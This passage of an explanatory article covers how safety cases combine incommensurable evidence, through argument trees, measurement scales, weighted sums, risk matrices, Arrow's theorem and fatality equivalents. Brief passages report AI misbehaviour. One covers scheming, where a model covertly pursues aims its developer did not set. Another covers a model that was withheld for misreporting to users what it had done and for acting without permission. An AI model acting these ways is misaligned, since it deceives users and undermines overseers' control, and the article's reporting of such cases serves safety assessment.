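# How safety cases combine measurements that cannot be directly compared

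## What is a safety case, and what does it have to combine?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the United Kingdom formally introduced the idea for its nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted it. Until 2024, researchers paid little attention to what a safety case would look like for a frontier AI system, meaning a general-purpose model about as capable as any in existence.

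The evidence in a safety case may include failure rates from a test rig, years of service records, a mathematical proof about a piece of software and the written opinion of a panel of engineers. Somebody has to decide from all of this whether the system may run. Aggregation means combining several measurements, risks or degrees of confidence into one figure or verdict. Decision makers need it because nobody can hold a thousand pages of results in mind at once, but it can also produce a reassuring number from a weak case.

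"Acceptably safe" leaves room for some risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper on the method's use in AI, treats a system as safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk. Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Engineers first look for hazards, which are potential sources of harm. They remove the hazards they can and try to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm from the rest. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that a nuclear plant always carries some chance of a radiological spill. The risk owner, or duty holder, then has to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

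Their AI example concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not set. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The remainder may count as residual risk that the developer accepts. But risk depends on both likelihood and severity, and the percentage measures only likelihood. The damage from one episode of scheming must be estimated separately, in a different unit.

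### Claims, argument and evidence

Engineers commonly build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about some object, such as "the model cannot perform this harmful task". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, such as a test result, a simulation or a set of field data. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

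The top claim, "the system is safe", is far too broad for any single test to support. The author of the case therefore splits it into narrower claims, and splits those again, until each one is narrow enough for some piece of evidence to settle it. The result is an argument tree. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, mention a protection system that must shut a plant down when the temperature exceeds 500 degrees. A small tree for such a system could look like this:

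- Top claim: the protection system keeps the plant safe from overheating.
  - Claim 1: the program gives the shutdown signal at every temperature above 500 degrees. Evidence: a formal proof.
  - Claim 2: the signal arrives soon enough to prevent damage. Evidence: timing measurements.
  - Claim 3: the equipment works when the plant needs it. Evidence: statistical reliability tests.
  - Claim 4: competent people built the system to accepted standards. Evidence: audit reports and staff records.

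The list leaves out the argument, which is roughly that a protection system can fail by computing the wrong signal, by sending the signal too late, or by being broken when it is needed. Claims 1 to 3 rule these failures out, and claim 4 gives some reason to trust the work behind them. If an assessor thinks of another way the system could fail, the argument is incomplete. For example, a temperature sensor might read 50 degrees too low, and improving the four existing pieces of evidence would not address that. Bishop and his co-authors, who worked at the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote that they often found the link between evidence and claim in software safety cases to be tenuous.

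Even this small tree has no common unit. The proof gives a true-or-false result, the timing tests give milliseconds, the reliability tests give a probability of failure, and the audit gives a person's judgement. Bishop and colleagues call these kinds of argument deterministic, probabilistic and qualitative, and prefer them in that order, other things being equal.

Trees for AI have the same structure. A safety engineer like Feakins would start from the top goal that the system causes no catastrophe. They would then take one hazardous event at a time, such as the system helping someone build a biological weapon, and set separate goals for the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

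The evidence at the bottom of such a tree is even more varied. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence into seven families, including formal methods, field data, comparisons with other systems and expert opinion. Tests after training are only part of what a safety engineer expects to see. Feakins and colleagues draw an analogy with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, with a simulated birdstrike test as one step among many.

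### Who writes the case and who judges it

The organisation that runs a system owns its safety case. Under *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, that organisation, called the duty holder, is legally responsible for the case whether staff or suppliers write it. When inspectors assess the case, they expect it to demonstrate both that the risks stay within any legal limits and that the operator has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable, so the safety case can still fail the assessment even if the plant meets every limit.

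Offshore oil and gas follow the same pattern. Under the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's (OMAR) *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025), the duty holder submits a case to OMAR, which can raise issues and return the case before issuing its decision. In its guide to an older set of offshore regulations, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warned operators that it was an offence to run an installation without a current case that HSE had accepted.

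At OpenAI, the people who write a safety case and the people who judge it work for the same company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by reward) run continues. The company treats full safety cases as a goal it is still working towards. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers review the case, and each should have the power to veto the run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted.

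By November OpenAI had gone further, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model may advance from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Lee and colleagues would also have a government body or an accredited third party examine the developer's case before approval.

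### Harms, test results and confidence

Safety cases combine test results, different kinds of harm, and degrees of confidence. All three can be expressed as percentages, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose tests find that a medical chatbot makes serious errors in 2% of its answers. Some of these errors injure patients, while others only cost them money, so the harms differ in kind. An assessor may also be 90% sure that the true error rate is below 5%. That 90% is a degree of confidence, so it should not be averaged with the 2%.

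Harms are hard to combine because they differ in what people lose. Feakins and colleagues cite a definition of catastrophe from the AI literature as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". This definition sets two thresholds but no rate of exchange between them. An accident that killed 800 people and did $900 million of damage would fall short of both, and the definition gives no way to rank it against one that killed 1,100 people and did no financial damage. A narrow definition also leaves out some harms, such as psychological damage from a model that flatters its users. If the severity of human extinction is infinite, any likelihood above zero makes the risk infinite, and no other harm affects the total.

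Test results raise a different difficulty, since developers and regulators apply different criteria to them. A metric is a quantity computed from observations, such as a test score or a failure rate. A threshold is the value of a metric or a risk beyond which a system is unacceptable or needs further safeguards. For example, in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" capability in biology needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Other tests have no fixed limit, and the assessor asks only whether the AI does at least as well as the people or software it would replace. A pass on one test can therefore mean something quite different from a pass on another. Lee and colleagues expect AI safety cases to face several criteria at once, some of them inconsistent.

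Confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to a claim being true. Bishop and colleagues recommend a separate tree for confidence, to keep claims about the quality of the case apart from claims about the system. In the overheating example, reliability tests might give a failure rate of one in a thousand. An assessor might still doubt that the tests resembled a real emergency, and better equipment would not resolve that doubt. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want the whole argument to support the top claim "with sufficient confidence". This requires a rule for combining the confidence in each smaller claim. ONR wants duty holders to allow for uncertainty without combining so many pessimistic assumptions that the overall result is far worse than the evidence warrants.

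### One answer from many measurements

However many measurements a safety case contains, the risk owner has to either approve the system or refuse it, as when deciding whether a plant can start up, and is accountable for the outcome. That decision is hard to make from a set of separate results, particularly in a hurry, and Barrett and colleagues see growing pressure on developers to move fast with less scrutiny. The risk owner also accepts the residual risk of the whole system, so it is natural to ask how large that total risk is.

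OpenAI faced such a decision in September 2026 over its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more often dishonest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both results counted against release, and OpenAI did not release the model. If it had become more dishonest but better at asking permission, OpenAI would have needed a way to weigh one change against the other.

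Decision makers can also consider a modified release, such as one to fewer users or with an extra filter, but they still have to say yes or no to it. They don't need to combine the results into one number to decide. A developer can instead require every result to meet its own limit, so that one failure blocks the release, much as one manager's veto is enough to stop a training run under OpenAI's guidelines.

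### The example system

The AI system in this example and all its numbers are invented. Its developer wants to release it to the public as a general assistant and has five results. The figure in brackets is the uncertainty, which is how far the true value could plausibly lie above or below the measured one.

| Measurement | Result | Limit | Distance to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a biology test | 62% (10 points) | at most 70% | 8 points |
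| Steps completed in a cyber exercise | 12 (2 steps) | at most 16 | 4 steps |
| Medical answers with serious errors | 2% (1 point) | at most 5% | 3 points |
| Harmful requests that a filter stops | 94% (2 points) | at least 90% | 4 points |
| Expert panel's rating of the risk | "low" | at most "low" | none |

The biology test covers knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so a high score counts against the system. The cyber exercise is a simulated multi-step attack on a computer network. The panel chose from four levels: negligible, low, moderate and high.

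All five results meet their limits, but they have no common unit. Three are percentages of different things (test questions, medical answers and harmful requests), so a percentage point on one is not equivalent to a percentage point on another. The cyber result is a count of steps, and the sixteenth step may be far harder than the first. The panel's rating gives only an order, with no defined distance between "low" and "moderate".

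A higher number is better for the filter but worse for the biology test, the cyber exercise and the medical errors. The results also differ in how close they are to their limits. If the uncertainty were counted against the system, the cyber exercise would stand at 14 steps, the medical errors at 3% and the filter at 92%, all still acceptable, but the biology score would stand at 72%, which is over the limit. The panel's rating is already the highest that would pass.

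How much one measurement matters can also depend on another. The filter lets through 6 harmful requests in every 100, and how much those 6 matter depends partly on how much biology the model knows. To average the five results, a developer would first have to decide how many points on the biology test should count as much as one step in the cyber exercise.

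## When does it make sense to add or average two measurements?

Anyone can add two numbers, but the sum means something only if the numbers carry enough information about what they measure. A rating of "moderate" carries less information than a weight in kilograms, even if somebody writes the rating down as a 3. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurements into scale types according to the arithmetic they allow, and Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses his scheme to criticise common methods of risk assessment. A nominal scale only sorts things into kinds, such as apples and pears. Most safety measurements use one of these three scales:

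| Scale | Example | Permitted change | What survives the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | low, moderate, high | any new labels in the same order | which of two ratings is higher |
| Interval | temperature in Celsius | a new unit and a new zero point | also which of two differences is larger |
| Ratio | weight, distance, failure rate | a new unit | also how many times larger one value is |

A conclusion is meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted change of units or labels. For example, 20°C is warmer than 10°C, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 68 and 50. Saying that 20°C is twice as warm is not meaningful, because 68 is not twice 50. Comparing average temperatures is meaningful, because a month with a higher average in Celsius also has a higher average in Fahrenheit.

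Comparing averages fails the test on an ordinal scale. Suppose a panel rates two systems for two hazards, using four levels numbered from 1 (negligible) to 4 (high). System P gets 2 and 2, and system Q gets 1 and 4. P has the lower mean risk, 2 against 2.5. The panel could instead number the four levels 1, 5, 6 and 7, which would be just as valid because the order is the same. P's ratings would then be 5 and 5, with a mean of 5, and Q's would be 1 and 7, with a mean of 4. Q would now look safer, even though the panel's judgments of both systems hadn't changed.

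Assessors use different numbers for the same levels. Krisper lists several ways to number five levels from "very low" to "very high", including 1 to 5, 0 to 4, −2 to 2, and the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. With 1 to 5, two "medium" ratings have the same mean as one "very low" and one "very high". With the doubling series, the first pair has a mean of 4 and the second a mean of 8.5. Starting at 0 also causes a problem when assessors multiply ratings, because a single 0 makes the product 0 whatever the other ratings are.

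Some conclusions from ordinal ratings hold under any relabelling that preserves their order. A system with the better rating on every hazard stays better, and a rating that meets its limit still meets it, because the limit is relabelled too. P's worst rating also stays below Q's, but only because both hazards share one scale. If each hazard had its own scale, an assessor could relabel the first as 1, 9, 10, 11 and leave the second unchanged. P's worst rating would then be 9 and Q's would be 4.

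### Units, normalisation and weights

Ratio scales allow much more arithmetic, but they don't make it sensible to average different quantities. The example system completes 12 steps of the cyber exercise and makes serious errors in 2% of its medical answers. Suppose a second version completes 10 steps and makes serious errors in 3% of its answers. Lower is better on both measures. Averaging the raw numbers gives 7 for the original and 6.5 for the second version, so the second version scores better. If the developer counts errors per thousand answers instead of per hundred, the averages become 16 and 20, and the original scores better.

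The usual remedy is normalisation, which means converting each measurement to a common range such as 0 to 1. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, do this for self-driving cars, in a paper first presented at a conference in 2020. One of their measurements is the average distance, in metres, between where the car places an object and where the object really is. They give full marks to an error below 0.8 metres, about one pedestrian's step, and no marks above 2.5 metres, where the mistake could lead to minor injuries. Between these values the score falls in a straight line:

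normalised score = 1 − (error − 0.8) / (2.5 − 0.8)

An error of 1.65 metres therefore scores 0.5. The two end points need a justification, since they determine how much each centimetre matters.

After normalisation, an assessor can calculate a weighted sum by multiplying each score by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adding the results. The weights and the ranges used in normalisation together determine how large a gain on one measure makes up for a given loss on another. A weight is therefore better understood as part of this exchange rate than as the importance of a measure.

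For example, suppose the developer scores the medical errors from 1 (no errors) down to 0 (the 5% limit), and the cyber exercise from 1 (no steps) down to 0 (the 16-step limit). Each percentage point of errors then lowers the medical score by 1/5, and each cyber step lowers the cyber score by 1/16. In an average with equal weights, one percentage point of errors counts as much as 3.2 steps. The second version completes two fewer steps, but its error rate is one percentage point higher, so it averages 0.3875, below the original's 0.425.

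If the developer had instead set the zero mark for medical errors at 10%, one percentage point would be worth only 1.6 steps. The second version would then score higher, 0.5375 to 0.525, even though the weights are equal in both calculations. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement such as "we weighted medicine and cyber security equally" unless they also know the ranges.

A developer could instead start from the exchange rate and ask how many extra cyber steps they would accept in return for one percentage point fewer medical errors. The answer may vary because later steps may be much harder than early ones, in which case no single rate is right. Although a count of steps is on a ratio scale, the danger is not necessarily proportional to the count.

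### Compensation

A rule allows compensation if a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. The weighted sum does, at the same rate however bad the bad result is. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is a weighted sum with equal weights. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, so it falls towards zero if either score does. The minimum is simply the worse score, and allows no compensation at all. Take three invented systems with two scores each, where 1 is best:

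| System | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.3 |

The arithmetic mean puts Z first and Y last. The geometric mean also puts Z first, but puts X last. The minimum puts Y first. More measurements would not settle which order is right, because the methods differ in how far a high score on one measurement can make up for a low score on another.

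The geometric mean has the advantage that changing the unit of one measure, say from kilograms to grams, doesn't change the ranking, because every system's mean grows by the same factor. This works only for ratio scales, because moving the zero point can change the ranking. The minimum needs a common scale, but the scale can be ordinal. Its drawback is that it depends only on the worst result, so scores of 0.4 and 0.4 tie with 0.4 and 1.

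Volk and colleagues chose a weighted sum for their overall score. It combines a score for detecting objects, S_D, with a score for tracking them as they move, S_T:

S = w_D S_D + w_T S_T, where w_D + w_T = 1

In a simulated drive on a country road, a test system scored 0.32 for detection and 0.83 for tracking. With equal weights, its overall perception score was 0.58. The paper divides the range from 0 to 1 into five verbal classes, which rate the system's detection as "bad", its tracking as "excellent" and its overall perception as "good". The overall rating depends heavily on the weights. A weight of 0.4 on detection would give 0.63, which is "very good", and a weight of 0.9 would give 0.37, which is "bad".

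The score does limit compensation in one respect. If the car misses an object that it might hit, the researchers multiply both S_D and S_T for that moment by a penalty factor. The factor is 0 when a death is likely, so good tracking cannot make up for the miss. It is 0.5 for a risk of serious injury, 0.75 for minor injury and 0.9 for almost no effect. The values 0.5 and 0.75 come from dividing the range into four equal steps, not from injury data, so the formula is multiplying by ordinal labels.

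Some of the same researchers have since moved away from the weighted sum. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines a score for detecting objects with a score for detecting lanes, using a power mean that gives more influence to the worse score. The formula takes each score's shortfall from 1, raises it to the fifth power, averages the results, takes the fifth root and subtracts that from 1. An exponent of 1 would give the arithmetic mean, and a very large exponent would give nearly the lower score. For the country road's scores of 0.32 and 0.83, the formula gives 0.41, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.58.

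They also changed the names of the classes:

| Score | Volk and colleagues | Gamerdinger and colleagues | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | insufficient | insufficient | high risk of death |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | bad | very bad | risk of serious injury |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | good | bad | low probability of minor injury |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | very good | good | low risk of damage to the car |
| 0.8 to 1 | excellent | very good | safe state very likely |

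A score of 0.58 went from "good" to "bad" when the names changed, although the description of the expected harm stayed the same. Both teams caution that their scores cover only a vehicle's perception and so cannot guarantee its safety.

How much a missed car matters depends on whether the vehicle has located its own lane, and Gamerdinger and colleagues also adjust their combined score for this. If the vehicle has located its lane and the missed car is in the next one, they raise the score slightly. If the missed car is inside what the vehicle detects as its own lane, they lower the score, and lower it further the sooner a collision would occur. No choice of weights can reproduce this adjustment, because a weighted sum gives each measure the same effect whatever the values of the others. A weighted sum would have the same limitation with the example system's filter and biology score.

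### Risk matrices and risk priority numbers

Many industries combine ratings with a risk matrix, a table with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of severity along the other. Each cell gives an overall rating, such as low, medium or high risk. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can also give very different risks the same overall rating, and it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

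Krisper repeats an example from Cox about fuel leaks, using the risk matrix in an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would probably get the highest frequency rating, but the small leak is rated a medium risk because its severity counts as negligible, while the big one is rated high. Over a week, however, the small leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the big one.

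The matrix does worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain how Cox built such a case. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with values below 0.5 counted as low and the rest high, and risk is frequency times severity. The matrix's four cells rate two lows as low risk, two highs as high risk, and one of each as medium risk.

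Now suppose that the frequency of every hazard equals 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05, so its risk is 0.035, and it falls in the matrix's medium category. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so its risk is 0.14, but it falls in the low category. Every "medium" hazard on this line is less risky than every "low" one, so a random ranking would be better than the matrix's. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that frequency and severity are quite often negatively related in practice, since many situations involve a mix of frequent small losses and rare large ones.

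Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much this mattered with real data, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, the condition Cox warned about, yet the matrix ranked the infections sensibly. It rated the Epstein-Barr virus, with a calculated risk of 90, as moderate, and every infection it rated low had a calculated risk of 3 or less. However, the risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found reversals only after adding invented infections that fitted the trend in their data. They concluded that Cox was right in theory, that the problem had limited practical scope in this case, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

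This defence is fairly weak because none of the twelve infections fell in the high or very high categories, where an error would matter most. The severity values were also the researchers' own judgements, in powers of ten, so the matrix and the calculation that checked it shared some inputs. Julian Talbot (2018) makes a more modest case for matrices. He accepts Cox's list of limitations but finds matrices very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data, uses that don't require every verdict to be correct.

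A matrix can also be better or worse designed. Cox set out three conditions for a consistent one, which Krisper summarises:

- Every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom category.
- A small change in the inputs cannot move a hazard straight from the bottom category to the top.
- Risks of about the same size get the same verdict.

For a matrix with evenly spaced levels and three verdicts, these conditions allow only one way to fill in a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix, and two ways to fill in a five-by-five.

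In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a product can fail and rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. Suppose failure A has ratings of 10, 2 and 2, and failure B has ratings of 4, 4 and 4. A gets 40 and B gets 64, so the engineers would fix B first, although A is as severe as the scale allows. If they replaced the labels 1 to 10 with a doubling series from 1 to 512, A would get 2,048 and B would get 512, which reverses the order. The risk priority number therefore fails the relabelling test, as the mean does.

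Krisper also objects that the severity scale puts annoyances, failures of secondary functions, failures of the main function and dangers to life on one scale from 1 to 10, as if they were amounts of the same thing. Krisper's other objection is that a failure that is easy to detect gets a much lower number, although detecting it does not make the hazard less severe. Detection can still reduce the risk by keeping a faulty product away from its users, so the detection rating belongs somewhere in the analysis, but it is doubtful whether it should be multiplied by the other two ratings.

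Adding ranks can make sense if each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. For example, if each level of frequency and severity is ten times the previous one, adding the two level numbers is like adding logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the real quantities. The car industry's hazard analysis adds ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic but finds their levels too vague. For exposure, the standard's guidance distinguishes "a few times a year" from "once a month or more often" but doesn't define the boundary between them. A borderline rating can move a product down one safety class and, by his estimate, halve the work of developing it.

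### What the standards allow

IEC 31010 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on techniques for assessing risk. Barker, Groom and Hogan (2025), in *A Risk Aggregation Approach to Support Risk Assessment*, quote it as stating that "qualitative or semi-quantitative measures of risk cannot be directly aggregated". Qualitative measures are words such as "minor". Semi-quantitative measures attach a range of numbers to each word, such as "critical, 1 to 10 deaths".

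According to the same standard, however, assessors can "combine" such measures and bring together relevant data to help decision makers. Barker and colleagues reasonably find this ambiguous. It could mean that assessors may set the ratings side by side but not calculate a total. Or the word "directly" could mean that they may calculate a total after converting the ratings into proper quantities. The 2009 edition, which IEC (2019) replaced, was clearer about risk matrices. According to a passage quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, no number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one.

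Barker and colleagues, who work on safety for naval ships, converted risk ratings to numbers so they could add them. They compared a crewed ship with an uncrewed one, listing ten risks for each. The risks fell into two classes, and the uncrewed ship had fewer in the more serious class, so it looked safer. The team then replaced each rating with the range of numbers it represented, expressing injuries and environmental damage as equivalent deaths, and added up the results. They concluded that the uncrewed ship had the higher overall risk.

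The numbers don't really support either ranking. The upper ends of the two totals were 0.0048 for the crewed ship and 0.0064 for the uncrewed ship, but each was at least about 250 times the lower end, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely. When the team allowed for risks that make one another more likely or more serious, the crewed ship came out worse again. Converting ratings into ranges is still better than averaging their labels, because the width of the range shows how little we can conclude from the ratings. Barker and colleagues recommend reporting the range and using the total only to support a decision.

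### Arrow's theorem

Economists study a similar problem in social choice theory, which is about how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Tests can take the place of voters. Suppose one test ranks three versions of a system A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three tests rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. A majority vote gives no best version, because each version loses to another.

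Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must produce a consistent overall ranking from any possible set of individual rankings. Arrow asked for three more properties:

- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two.
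- No single voter's preferences always decide the outcome.

No rule has all of these properties.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Test results often contain more information than that, so the theorem does not rule out combining them. If all the tests share one scale, even an ordinal one, assessors can compare the versions by their worst result. If the tests share a unit, assessors can add the results. If each test has its own ratio scale and all the scores are positive, they can use the geometric mean. But Arrow's result still holds for interval scales with unrelated units and zero points, even though these are more precise than rankings. And even when a common scale makes it possible to add the results, it does not determine the right weights.

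Arrow's theorem applies only to ranking three or more options, so it does not cover many safety decisions, such as checking one system against a fixed limit for each test. Its ban on a dictator, a single voter who always decides the ranking, is also less compelling for tests than for people, because letting one test decide ignores nobody's vote. For example, a regulator could always compare designs by expected deaths first and consider cost only to break a tie. That rule is consistent, even though it makes expected deaths a dictator in Arrow's terms.

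## How are different kinds of harm put on one scale?

Safety engineers usually convert every harm into either deaths or money. Somebody has to choose the conversion rates between harms such as a broken leg, a death and an oil spill, because no formula can supply them. Engineers may then give large accidents extra weight.

### Fatality equivalents

A fatality equivalent expresses a lesser harm as a fraction of a death. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, uses such equivalents in Formal Safety Assessment, its method for developing new safety rules. The United Kingdom proposed the method in 1993. IACS, an association of the societies that inspect and certify ships, reports in *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) that IMO has received more than 15 Formal Safety Assessment studies.

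IMO's guidelines contain an example scale, which Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) reproduces:

| Level | Harm to people | Damage to the ship | Equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | one injury, or only slight ones | some equipment damaged | 0.01 |
| 2, significant | several injuries, or serious ones | ship damaged, but not badly | 0.1 |
| 3, severe | one death, or several serious injuries | ship badly damaged | 1 |
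| 4, catastrophic | more than one death | ship lost | 10 |

Each severity level is ten times the one below, and IMO's frequency levels work the same way, so assessors can add the two level numbers. Frequency level 3 means once a year in a fleet of 1,000 ships, and level 2 means once a year in a fleet of 10,000. One death (severity level 3) at frequency level 3 gives 3 + 3 = 6, and ten deaths (severity level 4) at frequency level 2 give 4 + 2 = 6. In both cases, the expected number of deaths is one per 1,000 ship-years. Germany and IACS wanted the guidelines to emphasise the word "example" so that nobody would mistake the table for a standard one.

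Britain's railways add up deaths and injuries in a unit called fatalities and weighted injuries. The current weights appear in RSSB's *GB mainline railway*, a glossary from the industry's safety body:

| Harm | Number that equals one death |
|---|---|
| Specified injury, such as a broken leg, to a worker on duty | 8 |
| Injury that sends a passenger straight to hospital | 40 |
| Other injury that keeps a worker off normal duties for over a week | 100 |
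| Any other physical injury | 1,000 |
| Shock without physical injury | 1,000, or 100 if it keeps a worker off for over a week |

A year with 2 deaths, 16 specified injuries, 80 passengers sent to hospital and 1,000 minor injuries would therefore come to 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7.

Which of two accidents counts as worse can depend on the weights. Suppose one accident causes one death and 5 serious injuries, and another causes no deaths and 20 serious injuries. If a serious injury counts as a fraction w of a death, the first accident totals 1 + 5w and the second totals 20w, so the second is worse only if w is above 1/15.

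The railway's own weights fall on both sides of 1/15. Suppose each serious injury is a broken leg that needs two days in hospital. The industry's older scale classed this as a "major" injury and counted it as 1/10 of a death, whoever suffered it. The totals are 1.5 and 2, so the second accident is worse. On the newer scale, a broken leg counts as 1/8 if the injured person is a worker on duty, and the second accident is still worse. But if the injured are passengers taken straight to hospital by ambulance, each broken leg counts as 1/40. The totals are 1.125 and 0.5, so the first accident is worse.

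It's hard to see why a passenger's broken leg should matter a fifth as much as a guard's. The industry introduced the newer scale on 21 January 2021, and according to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), the main reason was to match the injury categories in the national reporting rules. A 2007–08 industry research project, *The Weighting of Non-Fatal Injuries*, had tried to find a firmer basis for the weights.

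### Money values for harm

To decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, an assessor has to compare deaths with money. British railway companies calculate the benefit in money by multiplying the expected reduction in risk by a "value of preventing a fatality". As RSSB explains, a company must adopt the measure even if it costs more than the benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, so the comparison deliberately favours safety.

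IMO divides the cost of a safety measure by the number of deaths it would prevent, and compares the result with a limit. The limit was $3 million per death, and in 2024 Germany and IACS supported a Norwegian proposal to raise it to $8.7 million, a figure based on 2019 data. Suppose a fire-detection system costs $5 million over its lifetime and would prevent one death on average. The same system would fail under the $3 million limit and pass under the $8.7 million limit.

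The limit also covers the injuries that usually accompany deaths. If a measure prevents only deaths or only injuries, the limit is half as high. IMO derived a value of about $42,000 for a year of healthy life by dividing the half of the limit that covers injuries by 35. With the proposed limit, the same division gives about $124,000.

An assessor can also subtract a measure's economic benefits from its cost. If the fire-detection system saves $3 million worth of cargo, its net cost is $2 million, and it passes with either limit. Germany and IACS recommend looking at the gross cost first, because estimates of the economic benefits add uncertainty. A measure that passes on gross cost doesn't need those estimates. Germany and IACS also warn that ranking measures by cost per death prevented favours those that reduce risk only a little. For example, a $10,000 measure that prevents 0.01 deaths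 costs $1 million per death prevented, so it ranks above a $4 million measure that prevents one death, although it saves a hundredth as many lives.

Putting a money value on each death also lets an assessor rank the two accidents that the AI definition of catastrophe left unranked. One killed 800 people and did $900 million of damage, and the other killed 1,100 people and did none. At $3 million per death, both total $3.3 billion. At $8.7 million per death, the second is worse, with a total of $9.57 billion compared with $7.86 billion for the first. To apply this to the misuse of an AI system, an assessor would first need an estimate of the expected harm.

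### The risk integral

Expected deaths are the simplest way to total up the risk of fatal accidents. The assessor multiplies the frequency of each accident by the number of people it would kill, and adds the results. But many people consider one accident that kills a hundred worse than a hundred accidents that kill one person each. The risk integral allows for this by raising the number of deaths to a power:

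risk integral = sum of f × N^a

Here f is the frequency of an accident, N is the number of deaths, and a sets the extra weight given to large accidents. If a is 1, the formula gives expected deaths. Barker and colleagues cite the Health and Safety Executive as recommending 1.4.

A yearly chance of 1 in 100 of one death and a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of a hundred deaths both give 0.01 expected deaths a year. If the number of deaths is raised to the power a = 1.4, however, the first risk scores 0.01 × 1^1.4 = 0.01 and the second scores 0.0001 × 100^1.4, which is about 0.063, or 6.3 times as much. The ratio would be 2.5 with a = 1.2 and 100 with a = 2.

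A value of a above 1 can lead a regulator to choose a design with more expected deaths. Suppose one design has a yearly chance of 5 in 100 of causing one death, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a hundred. The first has a risk integral of 0.05 and the second 0.063, so the regulator would choose the first, even though it has five times as many expected deaths. Somebody who thinks that every death matters equally should therefore reject any value of a above 1. One reason to accept such a value is that a very large accident can do damage that the death toll leaves out, for example by overwhelming hospitals.

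The exponent increases the weight of harms greater than one death but reduces the weight of smaller ones. An injury equivalent to 0.01 deaths becomes 0.01^1.4, or about 0.0016, so it counts about a sixth as much as it would without the exponent. An assessor who combines fatality equivalents with the risk integral therefore reduces the weight of isolated injuries, perhaps without meaning to.

Regulators use this approach. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, lists an approximate risk integral as one way to show that the risk to society is broadly acceptable.

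### Crewed and uncrewed ships

The comparison of two naval ships by Barker and colleagues uses both fatality equivalents and the risk integral. They distinguish three types of aggregation:

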